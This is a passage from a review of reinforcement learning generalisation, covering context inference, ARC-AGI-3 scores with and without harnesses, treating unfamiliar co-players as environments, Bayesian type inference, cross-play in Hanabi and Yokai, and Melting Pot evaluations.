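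Earlier methods trained the encoder to predict the next state and then left it unchanged while the policy learned. In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) instead trained the encoder and policy together, so that the encoder's output would hold what the policy needs rather than a full account of the dynamics. They report better results in unfamiliar contexts than earlier context-inference methods.

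Giving an agent the true context does not always produce better training results than having the agent infer it. Ndir and colleagues measured the reward that agents accumulated over training. With a simulated four-legged robot of varying weight, agents that inferred the context did best, and agents given the true weight did worse than agents with no information about it. In a task where a car of varying power has to climb a hill, agents given the true power accumulated about twice as much reward as those that inferred it.

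Some agents have a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the results of their actions and can be used for planning. Its predictions can get worse in a new room even if the rules stay the same. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained world models in one room of a four-room grid and measured their prediction errors in the others. Models that received the agent's coordinates made much larger errors in the other rooms. Models that received the distances to nearby obstacles stayed far more accurate, and models that received both fell between the two. Moving to another room changes every coordinate, even where a step forward has the same effect as before. Distances suit this change, so Mesbah and Wu treat the result for distances as an optimistic reference. The experiment still shows that failure in a new environment can result from a poor representation.

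### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a recent test of whether an agent can work out an unfamiliar environment while acting in it. The agent plays simple turn-based games on a grid of coloured squares. It gets a list of legal actions but no rules or stated goal, so it has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning. The agent is scored by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number that people need when they first play the game (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100 per cent means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

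Language models improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026. When the test came out in March, the best of the leading models scored 0.51 per cent on the non-public games. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on the standard setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56 per cent, using a program that runs offline.

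The same models do far better when the software around them preserves more of what they have worked out. The standard setup lets a model keep notes from one move to the next. A second setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. With the second setup, GPT-6 Astra's score at the same effort setting rose from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent, and Faisal reports 100 per cent for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 in July.

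Software can also organise the model's search for the rules. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything observed so far, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13 to 95 per cent, although they replayed low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent with an agent system it built.

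None of these changes retrained the model, so the improvement came from making better use of what it learned during the game. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' argument that an agent in an unfamiliar environment generally needs a memory. But the scores are hard to compare with those from Procgen. A Procgen agent has trained only on 200 levels, whereas a language model has trained on an enormous amount of text, which may well describe many games that work similarly.

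## Is an unfamiliar co-player just another unfamiliar environment?

If the context in a contextual MDP for a cooking game describes the other cook as well as the kitchen's floor plan, a new partner counts as a new environment, and methods for generalising to new kitchens should apply. Treating a co-player as part of the environment in this way can be made mathematically exact.

### Turning a cook into part of the kitchen

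In a Markov game with two agents, let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the robot takes action a and its partner takes action b. Suppose the partner follows a fixed policy σ, which chooses b in state s with probability σ(b | s). The robot has no control over b, so it can average over the possibilities:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

If we average the reward in the same way, the problem has only one agent and everything in it depends on s and a, so it is an ordinary Markov decision process.

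A robot and a partner cook in a kitchen with two states, "waiting" and "ready". In "waiting", each tries to get round the counter by walking either clockwise or anticlockwise. If they go the same way, the kitchen moves to "ready". If not, they block each other and try again. In "ready", they serve the soup for one point and the kitchen returns to "waiting". The robot's regular partner walks clockwise with probability 0.8, and a stranger does so with probability 0.1. If the robot walks clockwise with its regular partner, its chance of reaching "ready" on each try is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

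| The robot walks | Chance of "ready", regular partner | Soups per 100 steps | Chance of "ready", stranger | Soups per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 0.8 | 44 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Anticlockwise | 0.2 | 17 | 0.9 | 47 |

If a faulty swing door replaced the regular partner, blocking the clockwise route on 20 per cent of attempts and the anticlockwise route on 80 per cent, every number in the partner's columns would stay the same. A robot that sees only "waiting" and "ready" could never tell whether it was working with a person or a door, and the stranger would be equivalent to a door with a different fault.

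Garrido-Merchán states the general result that the best policy in the reduced environment is exactly a best response to the fixed co-players. Lanctot and colleagues rely on this when they train agents against fixed opponents, since any reinforcement learning algorithm can then find an approximate best response.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), the original paper on the Melting Pot test suite, treats unfamiliar co-players as part of the test environment. It calls the physical setting the substrate and the held-out co-players the background population, and defines a test scenario by averaging the transitions and rewards over the background players' policies. If seven of the eight players in a game belong to the background, the eighth faces a single-agent environment. This approach also saves work, because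 a training run can supply new co-players, whereas building a new test environment by hand is like designing a new computer game. Leibo and colleagues produced over 80 scenarios this way.

If partners are environments, methods designed for unfamiliar environments should also work with unfamiliar partners. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2021), in *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a game where two players each pull one of five levers and score a point if they pull the same one. A player can't reuse a lever until it has pulled all five. Each scripted partner repeats its own fixed order, so there are 120 possible partners. The learning agent trained with 60 of them and was then paired with the other 60, in episodes of 50 steps.

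The agent was a neural network with a memory, of the kind researchers use for unfamiliar single-agent tasks. When its input included its own last action and the last reward, it averaged 35.03 points with the unseen partners. An agent that knew the partner's order in advance would have scored 50, and one that pulled levers at random about 10. Without the reward as an input, the agent scored below random play, because it could not tell whether its guesses were right. This is good evidence for treating partners as environments, though these partners were very simple and did not respond to the agent's actions.

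### What the recipe takes for granted

The recipe turns co-player generalisation into the problem of the previous section only under three conditions. The co-player must follow one policy throughout, without learning from earlier episodes. It must come from a fixed distribution of co-players, and the agent's behaviour must not influence which co-players it meets.

Training several agents together always breaks the condition that co-players don't learn. If the regular partner gradually changes from walking clockwise 80 per cent of the time to 30 per cent, the robot's best response changes too, even though the kitchen is the same. As Garrido-Merchán explains, the learning algorithm's target then keeps changing, and the algorithm loses its usual guarantee of convergence. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that an agent can still treat the others as a source of unmodelled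 noise and apply single-agent methods, as many researchers do.

Deployment can break the other conditions. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. Better cars will sell more, so copies of them will make up more of the traffic. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) similarly point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that people often change their behaviour once an agent is introduced.

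But kitchens can also break these conditions. A floor wears down where the robot drives most, and an owner may send a capable robot to more difficult kitchens. These are limits of the contextual MDP as a model, and they come up more often with co-players. To show that co-players pose a distinct problem, one needs to identify a property that environments lack, and researchers have suggested several.

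### The number of possible partners

One suggestion is that there are too many ways to behave. A cook who can face 10 situations, has 5 actions in each and never acts at random has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible policies. Memory greatly increases this number. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, points out that if behaviour depends on the last n observations, each with m possible values, a full model needs up to mⁿ separate entries. A cook who considers the last three situations has 10³ = 1,000 histories to respond to, and so 5¹⁰⁰⁰ possible policies, a number with 699 digits.

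But there are many possible kitchens too. Ten tiles that can each hold one of five objects also give 9,765,625 layouts, and a real kitchen has more than ten tiles. CoinRun also has an enormous number of possible levels, yet Cobbe and colleagues' larger network needed to train on only 16,000 of them to do almost as well on new levels as on the ones it had trained on.

Difficulty depends less on the size of the policy space than on how many different responses the partners require. In the two-state kitchen, the probability that a partner walks clockwise can take infinitely many values, but the robot needs only two responses, walking clockwise if the probability is above one half and anticlockwise if it is below.

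### Partners who react

A cook whom the robot has bumped into may stop handing over dishes, whereas a door works the same way however the robot has treated it. But if the cook always reacts like this, her reaction is just another rule of the kitchen, and one can add whether the robot has bumped into her to the state and apply the same method as before. If the robot can't observe what the cook remembers, the problem is partially observed, as both Garrido-Merchán and Knott et al. note. Single-agent theory also covers such problems, but with weaker guarantees. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no learning algorithm can reliably cooperate with every adaptive partner.

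A co-player can also learn to take advantage of the agent. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 100 rounds, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against opponents that followed random fixed rules, and it learned to identify each opponent and adapt to it within an episode. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, exploiting its readiness to adapt and drawing it into cooperating on unfair terms.

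The recipe applies perfectly to the newcomer, because its opponent was frozen. But the frozen agent faced an unfamiliar environment that training had fitted to the frozen agent's weaknesses. Single-agent research has similar cases. Teachers in unsupervised environment design choose levels according to what the student does badly, and Garrido-Merchán notes that planning for the worst possible dynamics is mathematically a game against an opponent who controls them. But someone has to build such an environment on purpose, while a co-player can produce one just by pursuing its own goals.

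Weis and colleagues also found an effect that is difficult to explain in single-agent terms. When learning agents played half their episodes against each other and half against the fixed rules, they learned to cooperate. When they were also told which opponent they faced, they learned to defect. Extra information can never lower the best return available to a lone decision-maker, although it can complicate training. Here it removed the agents' need to adapt during an episode, and so each lost its chance to influence the other. The result comes from one very simple game, but it shows that knowing a "context" such as the opponent's identity can have consequences that knowing the weight of a load doesn't.

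### Where the training partners come from

A designer can write a program to generate varied kitchens. In self-play, the learning process produces the partners, and they may behave nothing like the people the agent meets later. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained together can do well in their tests only if self-play has adequately explored behaviour similar to the background population's. Training in varied kitchens doesn't guarantee this. In one task in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, self-play agents formed conventions despite training in many environments.

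Garrido-Merchán works through a game that shows how learners shape each other's training. Two agents each choose A, B or C. They earn 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B and 4 if both choose C. If one chooses A and the other B, they lose 20, and any other mismatch earns nothing. Early in training, each agent's partner is still choosing at random, so the average payoffs are:

- A: (10 − 20 + 0) / 3 = −3.33
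- B: (−20 + 6 + 0) / 3 = −4.67
- C: (0 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 1.33

Both agents therefore switch to C, so each then faces a partner who always chooses C. They receive 4 when they could have received 10, and neither encounters a partner who prefers A again.

Self-play leaves two kinds of gap in an agent's abilities, which Knott and colleagues separate with hand-designed tests in Overcooked. In some tests, the right action is the same whoever the partner is. If the partner already holds a plate and a pot needs onions, for example, the agent should fetch an onion. An agent that fails such a test has trouble with the situation. Only the other tests isolate the difficulty of dealing with an unfamiliar partner, because in them the right action depends on the partner. For example, the agent should get out of the way of a partner who insists on delivering the soup, and take over from one who has stopped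 playing.

A poor choice of training partners is a fault of the training method, and designers can avoid it by supplying partners from outside the training process, as Charakorn and colleagues did. Single-agent learners also influence their own training data, which is why longer exploration helped Weltevrede and colleagues' agents. But a program that generates realistic human partners is much harder to write than one that generates floor plans. Charakorn and colleagues used scripted partners partly because standard learning algorithms don't readily produce diverse ones.

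### What the other cook expects

Suppose the robot and a cook approach the same doorway from opposite sides. Whether the robot should go first depends on whether the cook expects it to. If the cook's habits are fixed, the recipe accounts for her expectations through her behaviour; for example, she might wait 70 per cent of the time. But she may have formed those expectations by working with this robot, or with others of the same model. Her policy σ then depends on the robot's policy, which the formula cannot represent because it holds σ fixed while comparing the robot's options.

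A co-player is most clearly unlike a fixed part of the environment, such as a door, when it is a copy of the agent. If two robot cooks run the same software, their designer can't change one's policy without changing the other's. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, discuss two identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma. In classical game theory, each agent should defect because its choice can't cause the other's. Agents that treat their own choice as evidence about what their copy will do would cooperate, and would earn more than if both defected. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational.

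Meulemans and colleagues trace the difficulty to standard reinforcement learning's assumption that an agent's policy is outside the world it acts in. This assumption does little harm when the world consists of objects such as counters and stoves, but becomes a problem when it also contains others who are trying to predict the agent.

Being predictable also gives an agent reasons to act that it wouldn't have alone. A robot by itself may try an unfamiliar route to learn whether it is faster. If a partner is watching, the partner also learns something about the robot. Garrido-Merchán points out that an agent may therefore give up some reward to conceal what it is or wants, and that this has no single-agent counterpart because a lone agent has nobody to signal to.

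### When an irrelevant detail starts to matter

A new co-player can also undermine representation-level generalisation. Bisimulation tests whether two states are equivalent by comparing the rewards and next states that follow each action. If we treat the co-player as part of the environment, both depend on the co-player's policy, so two states can be equivalent with one partner but not with another.

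A robot and its partner work in a hypothetical kitchen with a lamp that has no physical effect on cooking. Each fetches either an onion or a dish, and then the episode ends. They earn a point only if they fetch different things. The robot's regular partner always fetches an onion. A stranger fetches an onion when the lamp is on and a dish when it is off.

| Lamp | Regular partner fetches | Robot's best choice | Stranger fetches | Robot's best choice |
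|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Onion | Dish | Onion | Dish |
| Off | Onion | Dish | Dish | Onion |

With the regular partner, every action gets the same reward whether the lamp is on or off, so the distance between the two states is 0 and an encoder can safely discard the lamp. With the stranger, the reward for fetching a dish is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, so the distance is 1. If the lamp is on half the time, a robot that can't represent the lamp will score 0.5 on average whatever it does, even if someone tells it exactly how the stranger behaves.

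*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, more generally, merging states can make what happens next depend on the history, so that no Markov decision process over the merged states is faithful to the original. In the lamp example, if the lamp stayed the same for several turns, a robot that couldn't see it could do better by remembering whether a dish had worked last time.

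A new environment could also make such a detail relevant, for instance if the lamp showed which stove was working. But a designer who knows how kitchens work can usually say in advance which details have no physical effect, and data augmentation depends on this knowledge. Physics is a poor guide to which details matter to people. A cook can respond to anything she notices, including the lamp, the music or the robot's colour, so an encoder meant for every possible partner could discard almost nothing.

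How much this matters in practice is unclear. Most co-players ignore most details that are irrelevant to the task, such as the lamps in a kitchen, and a large network may have room for the extra information, as DreamerV3 did for the backgrounds in the cube-lifting task. There is also little theory on the question. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a dissertation, deals with a single learning agent and leaves the case of several to future work.

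### The partner as a hidden type

Defenders of the single-agent view can reply to most of these points that the robot should treat its partner's unknown identity as a hidden part of the state and infer it from what the partner does. Game theorists call this hidden variable a *type*. The idea goes back to John Harsanyi, who showed in 1967 how to treat uncertainty about the other players as uncertainty about a randomly drawn variable. Garrido-Merchán shows that, with one agent, this construction is the same as a family of environments with a hidden context. It also closely resembles Ghosh and colleagues' epistemic POMDP, with possible partners in place of possible environments.

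The robot starts with a probability for each type and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(type | history) ∝ P(type) × the probability that this type would have acted as the partner did

Suppose the robot in the two-state kitchen assigns equal probability to its partner being the regular one or the stranger. Walking clockwise then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and anticlockwise with probability 0.55, so the robot starts anticlockwise. If it sees the partner go clockwise, the probability that the partner is the regular one rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89 per cent, and the robot should switch to clockwise.

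A type can describe much more than a walking habit. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) treat each type as a program that takes the whole history of the interaction and returns a probability for each action. Such a program can learn and change over time, so this approach can handle a partner who learns, provided that the robot's list includes the way she learns.

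*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have written the types on the list by hand, trained them by reinforcement learning, and collected them from programs that students wrote for an assignment. Many recent systems have no explicit list and instead use a neural network to summarise a teammate's observed behaviour.

The method works well when the true type is on the list. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's classic result, which Albrecht and colleagues extend, is that an agent's predictions eventually come arbitrarily close to the truth if it gives some probability to everything that can actually happen. Albrecht and colleagues also show that an agent with a list of wrong types can still complete its task optimally if those types stand in a bisimulation relation to the true ones.

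An agent can sometimes cope with an unfamiliar partner without inferring anything about it. Knott and colleagues included tests they thought would require memory, such as whether an agent notices that its partner has stopped playing, but a hand-written agent with essentially no memory passed 75 per cent of them.

When the true type is missing from the list, the robot can become confident in the wrong one. Suppose its partner strictly alternates, walking clockwise on one trip and anticlockwise on the next. Each pair of trips has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under the "regular" type and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 under the "stranger" type. After 20 trips, the robot is 99.7 per cent sure that it has its regular partner. It walks clockwise every time and gets blocked on half its trips, although the partner is perfectly predictable. Albrecht and colleagues propose a statistical test that an agent can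 run during the interaction to detect such errors. But the same failure can occur with a door that alternates, so it doesn't distinguish co-players from other parts of an environment.

The approach becomes circular when the partner is also inferring the robot's type. Suppose two robots of the same design each have a list of cooks with simple habits. Each robot works out the best response to its beliefs, but that response isn't a simple habit, so neither robot appears on the other's list. The designer can add "a robot that infers its partner's habits" to both lists, but this changes each robot's beliefs and therefore its best response, so the new entry may already be out of date. As Loftin and Oliehoek put it, one player's starting beliefs must allow for the other's true beliefs, which themselves depend on the first player's.

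*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the history of this "grain of truth" problem, which is to find a set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. Kalai and Lehrer found a small set of this kind for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some round t, or until the other player defects if that happens sooner, and then defects for good. Whatever a player believes about the other's t, the best plan is to cooperate until shortly before the other is likely to defect, and this plan is also in the set.

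For richer sets, several researchers proved that no solution exists under various conditions. Wyeth and colleagues constructed a very large set that works, containing every strategy a computer could carry out. They use an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. A real computer could approximate the device's answers ever more closely, but there would be no way to tell at any point how close it had come. Their construction shows that consistent beliefs are possible, but it doesn't give a robot a practical way to form them. Working systems usually stop after a few levels of "I think that you think", and even this takes a lot of computation, according to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*.

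A designer can add a possible floor plan to the robot's list without changing the actual floor. Adding a possible partner, however, changes how the robot behaves, which can change the behaviour of a partner who is modelling the robot. An unfamiliar co-player therefore differs from an unfamiliar environment only if it adapts to the robot or reasons about it. Charakorn and colleagues' scripted partners did neither, so, mathematically, an agent that fails with such partners has failed in an unfamiliar environment.

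## How much do agents lose when they meet co-players they did not train with?

Agents that train together can adapt so closely to each other's habits that their training scores don't reliably show how they would do with other partners. To measure the loss, researchers replace the training partner with an unfamiliar one and compare the scores. Choosing the new partner is difficult. Researchers can readily produce many by running the same program again, but those agents may be much easier to work with than people.

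### Swapping partners between training runs

In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues introduced a measure called *joint-policy correlation*. They trained several pairs of agents separately, with the same algorithm and environment but different random seeds. They then paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run and recorded the average scores in a matrix. Scores for pairs that trained together are on the diagonal, and scores for all other pairs are off it.

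Suppose three pairs of kitchen robots learn separately and deliver these numbers of soups:

| | Partner from run 1 | Partner from run 2 | Partner from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot from run 1 | 20 | 5 | 19 |
| Robot from run 2 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Robot from run 3 | 17 | 4 | 20 |

The mean of the diagonal, D, is 20. The mean of the other six entries, O, is 9. The average proportional loss is

loss = (D − O) / D = (20 − 9) / 20 = 0.55

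The robots deliver 55 per cent fewer soups on average with a partner they did not train with, though no single pair's loss is close to that average. Robots from runs 1 and 3 happen to walk the same way round the counter and lose at most 15 per cent when paired with each other, while every mixed pair that includes a robot from run 2 loses at least 75 per cent.

Lanctot and colleagues used simple grid games in which each agent sees only part of the map. In laser tag, an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam, which sends the other elsewhere. In gathering, each agent collects apples. In pathfind, both agents earn a point once both have reached their destinations.

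| Game | Score, trained together | Score, trained apart | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |

The losses in laser tag grew with the size of the map, as the agents saw less of it. For the middle map, the paper gives a loss of 62.5 per cent, which doesn't quite match the two means it reports. An unfamiliar co-player lowers an agent's reward only if the agent's best action depends on what the co-player does. This is presumably why there was almost no loss in gathering and pathfind, which need no coordination.

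These scores add up both players' points, so a drop in laser tag means the pair made fewer hits in total. The measure would be useless in a zero-sum game, because every pair would score zero.

### Cross-play in Hanabi

In cooperative games, researchers usually call the same comparison cross-play and report the difference between the two means without dividing it. The best-known results come from Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They share a limited supply of hints about colours and numbers, and try to play cards in the right order for a maximum of 25 points. Because hints are scarce, players benefit from giving them extra meanings.

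In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with one of the best methods of the time, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 when paired with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as a signal to play its second.

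When Hu and colleagues also trained the agents to predict whether a card was playable, the cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 17.65. The score with training partners only rose from 23.97 to 24.09, so the two methods would have seemed about equally good from training scores alone.

An ordinary training setting can matter just as much. Many algorithms include an *entropy bonus*, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices somewhat random. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that the size of this bonus strongly affects cross-play. Earlier papers had reported very low cross-play scores in Hanabi for a plain algorithm in which each agent learns independently. With a larger bonus, their version of that algorithm did almost as well with agents it had not trained with as with its training partners,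 and beat every specialised method they compared it with.

A small game shows why rewarding randomness during training can help agents play with unfamiliar partners. Two agents each choose A, B or C. They earn 2 if both choose A or both choose B, −2 if one chooses A and the other B, and 1 if either chooses C. In self-play, a pair settles on A or B and earns 2. Agents from different runs earn 2 or −2 with equal probability, an average of 0, whereas agents that choose C would earn 1 with any partner. Against a partner that chooses at random, A earns (2 − 2 + 1) / 3 = 0.33 on average and C earns 1. A large enough bonus for randomness therefore keeps both agents random enough that they come to prefer C. After training, the experimenter removes the randomness by making each agent always take its most probable action.

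This doesn't work in every game. In Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make all the runs agree left the agents playing extremely badly. Still, the method's success elsewhere means that some of the huge losses in older papers came from the training settings, so those losses can't be taken as what agents normally lose with unfamiliar co-players.

### How strange is another run?

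Agents from different runs can also match by luck. If there are two equally good conventions and each run picks one at random, two runs will agree half the time, and in that case an experimenter who trained only those two would find no loss. Three runs will all agree a quarter of the time, and eight runs one time in 128.

A few weak runs can also distort cross-play results. In one experiment in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026), three of eight runs produced noticeably weaker agents. If every agent plays every other, 18 of the 28 pairings include at least one of those three. The paper therefore uses an estimate that counts each run in only one pairing with another run of the same version.

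Wolski and colleagues were mainly concerned that runs of one program share all of its code. If two companies built household robots from the same published method, each would write its own program and fill in the details differently. To imitate this, Wolski and colleagues made 22 versions of Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' method. Other-Play trains an agent with a partner for whom interchangeable things, such as the card colours in Hanabi, have been shuffled, so that the two can't rely on arbitrary signals. The versions differed in details such as the type of network and the learning-rate schedule, and Wolski and colleagues ran each one eight times.

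Half the versions played poorly even with their training partners, and Wolski and colleagues discarded them. Among the rest, agents that had not trained together averaged 4.89 points in Yokai when they came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different versions, a difference well within the margin of error. In this case, pairing agents from different seeds was as good a test as pairing agents from different versions. But the study covered only one game and one method, and a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions may be less sensitive than most to differences between versions.

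Agents trained by different methods are likely to differ more than agents trained by the same method. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) argues that cross-play alone is not a rigorous test, and also pairs its agents with 40 others from four self-play methods that were not designed for coordination. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a separate "held-out" cross-play score for partners from other methods.

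### Opponents kept back for the test

Another option, which also works in competitive games, is to test every agent against the same opponents, none of which took part in its training. Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2020) did this in *OPtions as REsponses* with Running With Scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors played on a map. Two players collect rocks, papers and scissors, and each sees only a small area. When one tags the other, the game ends and their collections determine the reward. The winner gains what the loser loses, and the amount is larger if the collections are more one-sided. A good player scouts to see which items are disappearing from the map, then collects whatever beats them.

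Vezhnevets and colleagues trained 14 opponents for the test. Twelve were specialists, four each for rock, paper and scissors. A specialist earned a bonus of 10 for every item of its own kind and lost 5 for every item of another kind. The other two opponents played for the normal reward.

Every type of agent in the study learned to beat the specialists when it trained against them. The researchers then trained new agents through self-play in groups of six and tested them against the specialists. Two standard types of agent scored barely above the chance level of zero. Since the same networks could learn to beat these opponents, the failure must have come from the self-play training. Vezhnevets and colleagues attribute it to poor exploration of possible strategies.

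Their own agent, OPRE, did much better. It has 16 low-level policies, called options, and a high-level policy that decides how much weight to give each one. It learns as follows:

1. After a game, the training program looks at what the opponent saw, which the agent could not see during play. It uses this to sort the opponent's situations into groups that matter for the agent's expected return.
2. Each option learns to respond to one group of situations, such as an opponent collecting rocks.
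3. The high-level policy learns to estimate the right group from the agent's own observations, which are all it has during play.

If z stands for an option, the resulting policy is

probability of action a = Σ_z (weight of z given what the agent has seen) × (probability that z chooses a)

Separating the decision about what to do from the skill of doing it helps the agent learn from its mistakes. If it collects rocks against a paper specialist and loses, its only mistake may have been choosing rocks. An ordinary agent can't tell a bad choice from poor execution, so it may get worse at collecting rocks, while OPRE can improve the choice without changing the skill.

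After self-play, OPRE generalised to the specialists better when measured by wins than by reward. It won most of the confrontations that it could win after training on them directly, but recovered only part of the reward because it won by small margins. For example, suppose the reward depends on the share of each item in a player's collection, as in a later version of the game. Against an opponent with only rocks, a player with two papers, one rock and one pair of scissors earns a quarter of the maximum. With ten papers instead of two, the player earns three quarters. Collecting only paper is the best plan against a rock specialist but risky against a clever opponent, and OPRE had met only clever opponents in self-play.

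A variant of OPRE that trained more directly for reward did better than OPRE against specialists it had met in training, but worse against unfamiliar ones.

### Melting Pot

Melting Pot extends this kind of test to many games. Each test pairs a familiar substrate (the physical setting) with an unfamiliar background population. Leibo and colleagues made the background agents by rewarding learning agents for particular events in the game and combining the resulting behaviours with simple scripts. In Clean Up, for example, berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river, and one background agent cleans only when others do.

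The agents under test are the focal population, and their score is the *focal per-capita return*. If m of the players are focal and Rᵢ is the expected return of player i, it is

focal per-capita return = (1/m) × the sum of Rᵢ over the focal players

A scenario is in *resident mode* when the focal agents are in the majority, as when six of a designer's robots work in a large kitchen with two strangers. This tests whether the robots' way of working still works with a few outsiders present. In *visitor mode*, the focal agents are in the minority. One robot might join seven strangers, which tests whether it can adapt to their conventions. Resident-mode scores need careful interpretation because the robots deal mostly with each other, so the strangers may have little effect on the average.

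Leibo and colleagues trained three algorithms, including OPRE, on 21 substrates. They scaled each scenario's scores from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best, expecting a randomly acting agent to score lowest and an "exploiter" trained on the test scenario itself to score highest. The agents often overfitted to their training partners, scoring well in self-play and poorly in the test. In the cooking games, though, no agent did better than chance even in self-play, so their poor test scores can't be used to measure how much agents lose with unfamiliar co-players.

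"Prosocial" versions of the algorithms, whose agents shared all rewards equally during training, usually did worse than self-interested agents in the test scenarios. In Stag Hunt, where cooperating is worthwhile only if others cooperate too, prosocial versions of two algorithms matched the ordinary versions in self-play but scored closer to random with unfamiliar co-players. They had met only cooperators in training and were easy to exploit.

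The exception was Clean Up, where only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than chance. The background players also generally earned more when the focal agents were prosocial, but the focal score does not count their earnings. An agent that helps its co-players at its own expense would therefore score badly.

In Melting Pot 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. V-MPO had ranked first in the original version, followed by OPRE and then A3C, a simpler algorithm. In the new version, an updated A3C ranked first and OPRE last. Agapiou and colleagues think this is mainly because they had added a component to A3C that rescales rewards. If so, the rankings partly reflect how well each algorithm learns a game, not just how well it plays with unfamiliar co-players.

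In several groups of games, including cooking and Running With Scissors, the trained agents scored about as well as a random agent when they played with unfamiliar players. In one type of cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones. It stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks, while the trained agents interfered with them.

Scores on the scale from 0 to 1 can also be misleading. In 16 scenarios, the original exploiter did no better than the random agent. Agapiou and colleagues trained stronger exploiters for five of these scenarios, but in the other 11 the scale had no useful upper limit, so other agents could look better than they were. In the game Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent appeared successful, though none had learned to cooperate.

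### A contest won without learning

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a 2023 public contest in which teams trained agents for four Melting Pot substrates. More than 600 people took part. Teams could develop their agents using 22 public scenarios, and 23 teams reached the final evaluation on 51 held-out scenarios. Eight of those teams beat the best of the earlier Melting Pot 2.0 algorithms.

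The winning entry used hand-written rules instead of machine learning, with a separate set for each of the four substrates, including a way to tell focal players from background players. Several top teams scored well partly at the background players' expense. In a video from a game about claiming territory, two focal agents remove the only background agent and then divide the land between them. This raises the focal per-capita return, but it is not the cooperation with strangers that the organisers had in mind.

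Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the final scenarios may have been more similar to the public ones than they had expected. The average over all scenarios also hid the fact that the top two teams did very well in a few substrates and badly in others.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results by labelling each scenario with the cooperative abilities it requires, then using a statistical model to infer how much of each ability an entry had. The top entries were more likely than others to score highly in scenarios that required none of these abilities, while some lower-ranked entries showed stronger cooperation. Eight teams beat the earlier algorithms, but this is therefore only weak evidence of progress in dealing with unfamiliar co-players.

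### Choosing strangers more carefully

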